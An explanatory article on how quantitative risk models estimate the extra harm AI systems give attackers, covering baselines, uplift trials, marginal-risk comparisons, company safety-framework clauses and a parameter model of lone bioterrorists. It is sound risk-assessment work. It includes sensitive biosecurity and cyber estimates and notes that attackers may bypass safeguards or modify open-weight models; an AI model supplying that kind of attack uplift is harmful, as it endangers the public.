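# How quantitative risk models represent the help AI gives to attackers

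## How a baseline risk model is built and what AI can change in it

A quantitative risk model combines estimates of how often something goes wrong, and how badly, into an estimate of the harm to expect over a period, usually a year. Engineers developed such models for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear power plants. Researchers have since adapted them to deliberate attacks in which the attacker can use artificial intelligence (AI). For example, the organisation SaferAI has modelled cyberattacks, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has modelled bioterrorism. The AI systems considered are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text and can answer questions or write computer code.

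AI companies already test their systems for dangerous skills, often with a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks used to score and compare systems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark score is an input to a risk calculation and cannot replace its result, because the harm depends on who attacks, which target they pick and how the attack unfolds, as well as what the system can do. If a system solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, that figure alone doesn't show whether yearly losses will rise by 1% or tenfold.

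The risk also depends on the kind of AI system. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It runs a program, reads the result and picks the next action, so it can do work that an attacker would otherwise do by hand. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot monitor those copies or take them back, whereas a company that offers its model only as an online service can refuse requests and close accounts.

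To measure how much an AI system adds to risk, analysts first build a baseline risk model, which estimates the yearly harm from a kind of attack without that system. Each number in the model is a parameter. Uplift is the change that access to the system causes in one parameter or in the total estimated harm, and marginal risk is the total with the system minus the total without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, but other baselines are possible and give different results.

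### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, calculate risk as the frequency with which attacks start, times the probability that an attack runs through to the end, times the harm that follows. They then split the frequency in two:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × end-to-end success × harm per success

An actor is a person or group that might carry out the attack, and an attempt is one try at the whole attack by one actor. End-to-end success is the probability that an attempt passes every required step. Harm per success is the expected damage from one successful attack, measured in money or lives. The model splits frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor because AI can affect it in two unrelated ways, by making an attack attractive to people who would not otherwise have tried and by letting each attacker work faster.

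The general idea is much older than these AI models. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers forms a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because it keeps only the average. A hundred attacks a year that cost $1 million each and one attack in a thousand years that costs $100 billion both average $100 million a year, but a government would prepare for them differently. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report a risk curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Multiplying is still a reasonable way to see how one parameter changes the total, and the average describes frequent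 crimes of similar size fairly well, but it describes very little about a catastrophe that may never have happened.

Analysts borrow two diagrams from engineering to estimate the probability of end-to-end success. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forward, branching at each safety system according to whether it operates. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces fault tree analysis and similar methods to the American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s.

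The most famous early application is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). A team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen drew event trees with thousands of possible accident paths, then used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data on pumps, pipes, valves and operator errors. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, when American commercial plants had run for only some 200 reactor-years without any. The method attracts people who study AI-assisted attacks because they too have few whole events to count but may know something about the parts.

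Murray and colleagues similarly start from the harmful event and split it into steps until an expert could put a number on each one. If an attempt needs every step (an AND gate in a fault tree), the probabilities multiply. If any one of several alternatives is enough (an OR gate) and the alternatives are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing.

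### An invented extortion attack

This example uses invented round figures for an imaginary kind of extortion against companies. There are 1,000 actors, and each makes 2 attempts a year. An attempt must pass four steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and each successful attempt causes $1 million of damage.

The actors make 2,000 attempts in total. Of these, 1,000 pass the first step, 400 the second, 200 the third and 100 the fourth. The end-to-end success rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%, and the yearly harm is 100 × $1 million = $100 million.

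Each probability applies only to the attempts that reach that step. The 0.5 at the third step is the success rate among the 400 attempts that passed the second, and it might be quite different for a random attempt. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the general rule that the probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Analysts who forget the "given A" can make large errors, because attackers who get through a hard early step tend to be the skilled ones and will do better than average at later steps.

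Now suppose that an AI system becomes available and exactly one thing changes.

| What changes | Attempts a year | End-to-end success | Successes a year | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $100 million |
| Twice as many actors | 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $200 million |
| Twice as many attempts per actor | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $200 million |
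| Second step rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $200 million |
| A second route of equal size | 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 | 5% on each route | 200 | $200 million |

A route is a distinct sequence of steps that leads to the same harm. "Equal size" means that the new route attracts another 2,000 attempts a year, with the same 5% success rate and the same damage per success. If the actors instead kept the new route as a fallback within their existing attempts, the OR rule would give each attempt a 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% chance of success, and the expected damage would be $195 million a year.

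The marginal risk is $100 million in all four cases, but an analyst needs to know which parameter AI has changed to test that figure and decide what to do about it. To support a claim that the number of actors will double, the analyst needs to know how many people want to commit this crime and what currently holds them back. A claim about attempts per actor requires measuring how many days an attempt takes with and without the AI system. Evidence for the change from 0.4 to 0.8 could come from a benchmark whose tasks resemble the second step, or from an uplift trial, which compares people who do a task with an AI system to people who do it without one. A new route is harder to establish, because somebody has to show that a sequence of steps that used to fail now works from beginning to end.

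The cases would also look different to the victims. If the number of actors doubles, companies face 4,000 attempts a year and stop 3,800. If the second step becomes easier, they still face 2,000 attempts and stop 1,800. A company that counts attempted attacks would notice the first change long before it added up its losses, but could miss the second.

Countermeasures differ in a similar way. If the extra actors are beginners who depend on one company's AI system, that company can screen its customers, and the police can try to deter the rest. If the second step has become easier, potential victims can strengthen their defences at that step. Halving its success rate would halve the harm in any of the first three cases, back to $100 million, because the model multiplies its factors together. If there is a second route, only the old route's harm falls, to $50 million. The new route's harm stays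 at $100 million, so the total is $150 million.

The parameters also differ in how much they can increase. A probability cannot exceed 1, so raising the second step's probability from 0.4 can multiply the harm by at most 2.5. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues do not estimate uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, which is reasonable because even perfect success at such a step would increase the harm by less than 18%. The numbers of actors and attempts have no such limit, and the same researchers expect disagreements over them to matter more for the result at first than disagreements over probabilities.

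### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues build the baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and have at least one specialist review each scenario. To test this review, they once gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to judge, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one scenario.

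Analysts cannot get the numbers for a new AI system from historical data, because hardly anyone has used it yet. They therefore look for risk indicators, which are measurable facts about the system such as benchmark scores, and ask specialists what these imply for a parameter, using a structured method called expert elicitation. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, the experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They then estimate, say, the chance that a criminal group with that system would get past a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which produces a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter. Each expert first answers alone, then discusses the answers with the others and may revise them. The analysts combine the final figures. One risk model can take the experts up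 to a month of part-time work.

Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions both essential and controversial. She says some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some bias their answers towards the decision they want. She advises using expert opinions only for the parts of an analysis in which the experts have real experience. That condition is hard to meet when the question is how a criminal would use a hypothetical AI system.

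Splitting an attack into more steps makes each question easier and brings it closer to what a benchmark tests, but the errors multiply along with the probabilities. If experts overestimate the probability of each of four steps by 10%, the end-to-end figure is 46% too high. With ten steps, it is about 2.6 times the correct value. Murray and colleagues add that experts may have different mechanisms in mind for the same narrow step, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

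A single number leaves out all of this, and the Reactor Safety Study shows what can go wrong as a result. Its executive summary presented the very low accident probabilities far more confidently than the data allowed. As the agency's historian Tom Wellock recounts in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised some of the calculations and the summary's "soothing tones", and the Commission disowned the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk, and the method slowly returned to favour.

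Experts now usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the bounds. These estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the second step succeeds in exactly 40% of attempts, chance still determines whether any particular attempt succeeds. Experts may also not know whether the rate is 40%. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends keeping the two separate by stating a probability for each possible frequency. For example, an expert might be fairly confident that the success rate is between 20% and 60%, with 40% the most likely value.

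Monte Carlo simulation uses such ranges to estimate a range for the total. A computer draws one value for each uncertain parameter, favouring the likelier values, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that in the extortion example the number of actors could be between 500 and 2,000 and the probability for the second step between 0.2 and 0.6, with everything else fixed. One draw might give 700 actors and a probability of 0.5, which makes $87.5 million. The next might give 1,600 actors and 0.3, which makes $120 million. The lowest possible result is $25 million and the highest $300 million, but both require two extreme values at once, so most draws fall well inside that range. The share of draws above a given sum is the estimated probability that the harm exceeds it, and plotting that share for every sum gives a risk curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick asked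 for.

The curve can be no more reliable than the ranges used to produce it. Murray and colleagues use ranges that represent uncertainty about average values but leave out how much individual attacks vary. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few enormous attacks do most of the damage, and they would model such extremes separately.

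## Which world without the AI system to compare with

In the extortion example, yearly harm was $100 million without the AI system and $200 million with it, so the system added $100 million a year. Analysts measure uplift against a comparison world, the situation without the AI system, so the result depends as much on the harm in that world as on the harm with the system. The example contained only one AI system, so removing it left no AI at all. Real attackers can already use many AI systems, and an analyst who removes one has to decide what to do about the others.

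### Four comparison worlds

An analyst can compare a world with the new system to one where attackers have no useful AI, one where they have internet search but no AI, one where they have every AI system already available, or one where a rival company will soon release an equally capable system anyway. The table applies all four comparisons to the extortion example, again with made-up figures. Harm with the new system is $200 million a year in every row.

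| Comparison world | Question | Yearly harm without the new system | What the new system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | How much has AI as a whole changed this crime? | $100 million | $100 million a year |
| Internet search only | How much does the system help beyond what people can look up? | $110 million | $90 million a year |
| All AI systems already available | How much does this release add to what attackers can already get? | $180 million | $20 million a year |
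| A rival releases an equal system in three months | How much does it matter that this system comes out first? | $180 million, rising to $200 million after three months | $5 million, once |

The first two worlds are similar, because criminals had search engines long before they had chatbots. They differ mainly in how analysts study them. Analysts usually reconstruct a world without AI from records of a whole society in the past, whereas an experimenter can limit a group of people today to search without AI. In the table, harm is $10 million higher for search without AI because today's web has more guides and ready-made tools than the web of a few years ago, including some that people wrote with AI.

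According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experiments on AI uplift for weapons and cyberattacks typically use internet search as the comparison. The research organisation RAND did so in an exercise in 2023 and 2024, and found that the language models of the time did not significantly improve plans for biological attacks compared with the internet alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A company cannot learn from that result whether its new model is more dangerous than last year's.

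In the last row, holding the system back would prevent only three months of extra harm. Harm would run at $180 million a year instead of $200 million until the rival's release, a saving of $5 million over the three months. After that the two worlds are the same, so releasing the system mainly brings the risk forward. The delay could still be worth more than $5 million if companies used it to strengthen their defences.

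This comparison needs a forecast of what competitors will do, and acting on that forecast can help make it come true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper about how much risk developers of the most capable AI systems should accept, warns that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Suppose companies A and B are both ready to release equivalent systems. A reasons that B will release anyway, so its own release adds almost nothing, and B reasons the same way. Both release their systems, and harm rises by $20 million a year, but neither company's estimate includes that increase.

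### SaferAI's baseline without AI

SaferAI uses the first comparison world for its cyber models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Attackers in the baseline may have some AI, as long as its benefit is negligible. The benefit counts as negligible if the AI would fail even the easiest task considered from the benchmarks that the paper later uses to estimate uplift. One of these benchmarks is Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions.

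The historical figures come from the security press, government agencies, police forces, and companies that sell security products or advice. Many of the sources cover roughly the previous two to three years. The researchers want older data because it describes a time before attackers used AI widely. As support, they cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. The researchers typically accepted any changes their expert reviewers suggested.

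The benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that AI gave attackers little help with difficult technical steps. But GPT-4o's score of 12.5% means it solved five of the 40 tasks, so it fits the definition of a useless system only if those five were easier than any the researchers used for their estimates. The scores also show very little about the less technical steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). A language model can write a convincing fraudulent email without being able to solve a hacking puzzle. If criminals were already using AI for this in 2023 and 2024, the records include some AI-assisted harm and the baseline is too high. For example, if $10 million of the $100 million extortion baseline was due to AI, the true baseline is $90 million, and AI adds $110 million instead of $100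 million.

The world with AI is also an extreme case. Murray and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. They also assume that attackers have complete access to a system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a company's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. This is a sensible way to study how AI could affect a type of crime. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between the two worlds to any one company's release, and that difference may overstate the current change in harm while many attackers use AI badly or not at all.

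### Comparing a release with systems already available

Some companies that publish open-weight models use the third comparison world. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new model for writing and analysing computer code with three open models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Each model attempted all 40 Cybench tasks ten times. The new model solved 10 tasks at least once, and the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that releasing the new model was unlikely to increase risk meaningfully beyond that from models already available, and published the weights.

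The test supports only the claim that the new model is no better at these tasks than models anyone could already download. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't check how much more dangerous each model might become after further training. Meta's model scored 25%, twice the GPT-4o score that SaferAI used as evidence of a world with almost no useful AI. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since Meta counted the best of ten attempts, but they show how a model can score well above one baseline and no higher than a later one.

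Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an even clearer example. It rates the risk from Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly, the highest score of the 13 models tested, but the next model scored 60.7%. The reference score for specialists was 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. On this test, Beam therefore adds almost nothing to what other open models provide, yet it scores about twice the specialist reference score.

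Reflection also ran a small trial with people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task with a dangerous pathogen, and could use only the AI system Reflection assigned them. Ten people used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, without knowing which one they had. Reflection describes no group that worked without AI. A specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody tried to carry them out.

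The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without this person, the group's average would have been roughly 1.1.

Chance could easily explain the difference. Suppose the same three people would have scored whichever model they used. If Reflection divided the 20 participants at random, two of the three would land in one group and one in the other 79% of the time. With only one scorer among ten Beam users, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

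Reflection says that the result is not statistically significant and treats it as one input among several, but still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The low scores partly support this. Nobody can score below zero, so on this scale AI cannot have improved the plans of the 17 people who scored zero. But without a group that had no AI, nobody can tell how much of the 56 points came from Kimi K3 and how much from the person using it. The trial could also easily miss a rare but important effect. If a system enabled one novice in fifty to succeed, a group of ten would have no successes 82% of the time. A trial of this size might have revealed that Beam was enormously more helpful than Kimi K3, and it found no sign of that, but it could not establish that either model was safe.

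### Marginal risk as a test for releases

A company or regulator might base a release decision on marginal risk because some harm would happen without the AI system. If a rule limited total harm from extortion to $90 million a year, it would forbid every new AI system in the example, including one that had no effect on extortion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which cites 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues, recommends that when AI worsens an existing danger, limits usually refer to the increase it causes. The paper recommends stating that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

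The argument is strongest for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reasons that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Withholding such a model would inconvenience its legitimate users and barely affect attackers. But according to the framework, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

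Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, also consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, and easier to measure than total risk. They are much more doubtful about using competitors' models as the baseline. A new system that is only as capable as an existing one can still add harm if attackers don't know about the existing one, find it hard to use, or can achieve more by using both.

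Attackers' awareness of an AI system can by itself make a large difference to the harm they cause. The original 1,000 extortionists make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time. Suppose an obscure AI system doubles its users' success rate to 10%, but only 200 of the extortionists have heard of it. Those 200 cause $40 million of harm a year and the other 800 cause $80 million, or $120 million in total. A famous company then releases an equally capable system with equally weak safeguards, and all 1,000 start using it. Yearly harm rises to $200 million. The release added $80 million a year, although the two systems would score the same on a test of their capabilities.

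Williams and colleagues think competitor comparisons are even less suitable for accidents. Harm from bad health advice, for instance, is likely to grow with the number of people who receive it, even if another company's chatbot already gives equally bad advice.

A more general objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten companies release AI systems one after another, and each system raises annual extortion losses by 10% over the level just before its release. If losses start at $100 million a year, they reach about $259 million after the tenth release. A rule that permits any release adding less than 15% would approve all ten.

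*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes stating the limit in absolute terms. This slows the drift, because the same percentage increase becomes a larger sum as losses grow. With a limit of $15 million per release, the first five systems would pass, and the sixth would fail because it adds about $16 million. But ten releases that each added $14 million would all pass and still bring losses to $240 million.

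Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so each open release raises the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects the idea that a developer could justify each open release by comparing it with the previous one, and calls this a "slippery slope". It accepts comparisons with other models as useful information, as long as they are not the only comparison.

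Marginal risk can also hide a large total risk when there are several developers. In the online discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasoned that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replied with an example of three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it would be 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, or 1/31 of the total.

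One reply to the drift objection is to fix the reference date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. Suppose a rule allows losses to rise to 50% above their 2023 level. After four of the ten releases, losses are 46% above that level. The fifth would raise them to 61% above it and exceed the limit, even though it adds the same 10% as the others.

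The fifth company could fairly complain that it is being blamed for its competitors' decisions. If the first four systems have open weights, stopping the fifth would still leave losses at $146 million a year. Comparing with a fixed date keeps the growth in losses from going unnoticed, but a company that adds little to that growth may be unable to do much about it.

Another reply is to cap the total and look for other ways to reduce harm as it approaches the cap, such as improving victims' defences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues think a gradual increase is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total. A cap would need such a body, because no company can see all the harm or control other companies' releases.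 Somebody would also have to decide how much of the permitted increase each company may use. The marginal figure would still help measure what a particular release contributes, but it can't be used to decide how much harm from all releases together is acceptable.

### Comparison clauses in company frameworks and European rules

Several AI companies have written competitor comparisons into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out the precautions they will take as their systems become more capable. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit versions in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. The table summarises the wording at that date.

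| Company | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could lower its safeguards if this did not meaningfully increase overall risk, but would say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer |
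| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta | The threat scenario would happen without this particular model | The model does not reach Meta's critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft considers how much capability its model adds to them |
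| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Amazon looks for material uplift beyond them |

These clauses can change quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic introduced the broader clause in October 2024 and replaced the whole policy with a new version in February 2026. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line that made its adoption of some precautions depend on other organisations, but it removed the line in September that year.

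OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed in the table, but they are difficult to check. The company would have to establish that the other system is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering OpenAI's own safeguards would not add much harm. Companies struggle to establish how capable even their own systems are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. The promise to remain more protective than the other developer keeps companies from immediately undercutting each other's safeguards, but they still only have to be more protective than the least careful company.

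Meta's wording causes a different problem when either of two systems would be enough for an attack. The attack would happen without the first system because the second is available, and vice versa. Neither is essential, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

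Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A clause that lets a company follow a less careful competitor can instead lower the safety standard. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

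European AI law does not clearly settle the matter. As Williams and colleagues read it, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding on security measures. This makes some sense for protecting weights, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent one is free to download. They find it less clear whether a company may use the same argument for safety measures, such as limits on what a model will help its users do.

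### Missing control groups and missing base rates

Analysts may struggle to observe a comparison world even after choosing it. A trial that measures uplift over internet search needs a control group without AI, which is becoming hard to find. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, many people use chatbots every day, and participants may have learned relevant skills from AI before the trial begins.

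If people in the control group use AI anyway, the trial will underestimate uplift. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group uses a chatbot, its success rate will be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, and the trial will show a difference of 15 percentage points instead of 20. An effective ban on AI could make the trial overestimate uplift, because people who have come to depend on chatbots may do worse without them than similar people did in 2022.

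Researchers can't solve this by relying on older trials, because the AI systems in them are also out of date. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in June 2025, one participant said that the research then shaping policy on AI and biology had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Comparing new systems with each other, as Reflection did, avoids the need for a control group, but it answers only the question in the third row of the table, not those in the first two.

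Baselines are also harder to estimate for rare attacks. Extortion is common enough for analysts to estimate a yearly rate from records, but an attack that has never happened has no base rate, the historical frequency that analysts normally start from. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophic attack has not occurred in 50 years. That record is compatible with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, which would make 50 years without an attack 95% likely, but also with 1 in 50 a year, which would still make it 36% likely.

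Suppose a perfect trial shows that an AI system doubles the probability. If an attack would kill a million people, the system adds 1,000 expected deaths a year under the lower estimate and 20,000 under the higher one. Although the trial has measured the relative change accurately, the absolute increase, which is needed to apply a limit on harm, is still uncertain by a factor of 20.

Analysts can narrow this range by estimating the parts of an attack separately, as the Reactor Safety Study did for core melts. Failed attempts provide some evidence about how many people want to carry out such an attack and where they get stuck. In biology, most attempts by non-state groups failed because the work was too complex, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But this evidence covers only people who tried, and an AI system that made the work easier could attract others who never tried because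 they thought they had no chance.

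## More people able to attack

An attack may be rare because few people want to carry it out, or because most of those who want to lack the ability. AI can directly increase the number of people with the ability. To represent this, analysts sort the population into groups by skill, estimate what share of each group could succeed, and raise those shares when an AI system becomes available. They then multiply by willingness, the chance that someone who could attack tries to in a given year:

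active attackers = sum over all groups of (people in the group × share able × willingness)

Suppose 10,000 people have the skills for the extortion scheme and 10% of them try it each year. These are the 1,000 actors who cause $100 million of harm. An AI system then gives another 10,000 people the same skills. If 10% of them try it too, there are 2,000 actors and harm doubles to $200 million. If only 2% of them try, there are 1,200 actors and harm is $120 million. If 30% try, there are 4,000 actors and harm is $400 million. Tests of the AI system might show that 10,000 more people have become capable, but an analyst couldn't tell from those tests which of these totals to expect.

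### Ability and willingness

Becoming more able to attack can also make people more willing to try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI study, compares someone who thinks a biological weapon would take a year of work for a 1% chance of success with someone who thinks it would take three months for a 20% chance. The second person seems more likely to try. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If so, some of the people whom AI makes capable of an attack will already have wanted to carry one out.

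Newly capable people could be less willing to attack than those who were capable before. Several experts told Righetti that people with different backgrounds may differ in how likely they are to turn to bioterrorism. Trained laboratory biologists know that such an attack is possible, and they have a better chance of succeeding. The FBI suspected an anthrax researcher, Bruce Ivins, of the 2001 letter attacks that killed five people in the United States. If people with more expertise are also more willing to attack, AI will add many capable people but relatively few attackers. Some newly capable people may never find out that they could carry out an attack.

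For crimes committed for money, the difference might be reversed. Someone with rare computer skills can often earn a good living legally, so a group that gets the same skills from AI may contain more people tempted to misuse them.

Multiplying ability by willingness also assumes that the two are unrelated within each group. Righetti cites research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent and prone to mistakes. If science graduates who want to attack are less competent than other science graduates, the multiplication overstates the danger, and an uplift trial with ordinary graduates would not reveal the error.

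### GovAI's model of lone bioterrorists

Righetti considers one narrow danger. An individual, or a group of up to five people, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory
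- the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they have to get materials and avoid the police
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt by a capable person causes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first three give the number of capable people, so Righetti has already accounted for the difficulty of the laboratory work. An analyst who also raised the success rate of each attempt because of AI's laboratory help would count the same gain twice.

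He groups people by education: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. The table gives his central estimates for today. Where his main AI scenario changes an estimate, an arrow points to the new value.

| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
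|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would succeed in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

An attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic for all groups, with or without AI, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. In another scenario, AI also helps find new viruses, which makes epidemics deadlier.

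The numbers of people are the best-supported estimates. For people with biology doctorates, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant American graduates a year. He multiplies this by 16 year groups (fewer than the 45 of working age, because older groups were smaller and may have learned less relevant skills), by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives roughly 90,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with other sources.

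Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. He estimates that 0.1% to 4% of science graduates could have the necessary laboratory skill at today's level of AI, which is between 20,000 and 800,000 people.

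Willingness to attack is even harder to estimate. Past attempts to get biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while a comparison with plots against American presidents suggests about 0.1. Specialists and forecasters in a larger survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100 for the same group. Righetti gives the survey less weight because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him.

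Public records probably miss many plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. He expects willingness to be harder to estimate than the other parameters, though government agencies may have private information about it.

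### How AI changes the estimate

Righetti ties his main AI scenario to two possible test results. In the first, a three-month randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. In the second, a separate exercise, science graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's earlier exercise.

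One change in the table, the rise from 1% to 11%, comes from the laboratory trial. The other changes are Righetti's judgements about what else would probably be true if AI were this useful. He reasons that such a system would also help biologists with doctorates, though less, so he doubles their laboratory success rate.

The third row shows no change from better attack plans because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Science graduates who can make a virus without AI must be unusually capable, so they would also do well at the parts of an attack outside the laboratory. Graduates who need AI to make the virus would do worse at those parts, but AI would help them with planning.

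No published trial has yet produced the laboratory result in this scenario. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete related laboratory tasks, although novices using the models got modestly further through the tasks. Those models are now old, and novices may benefit less than science graduates, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

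Participants in the trial might work for the full three months, but Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers would give up sooner. Adding the 10 percentage points from a positive trial directly to the model may therefore overstate the risk.

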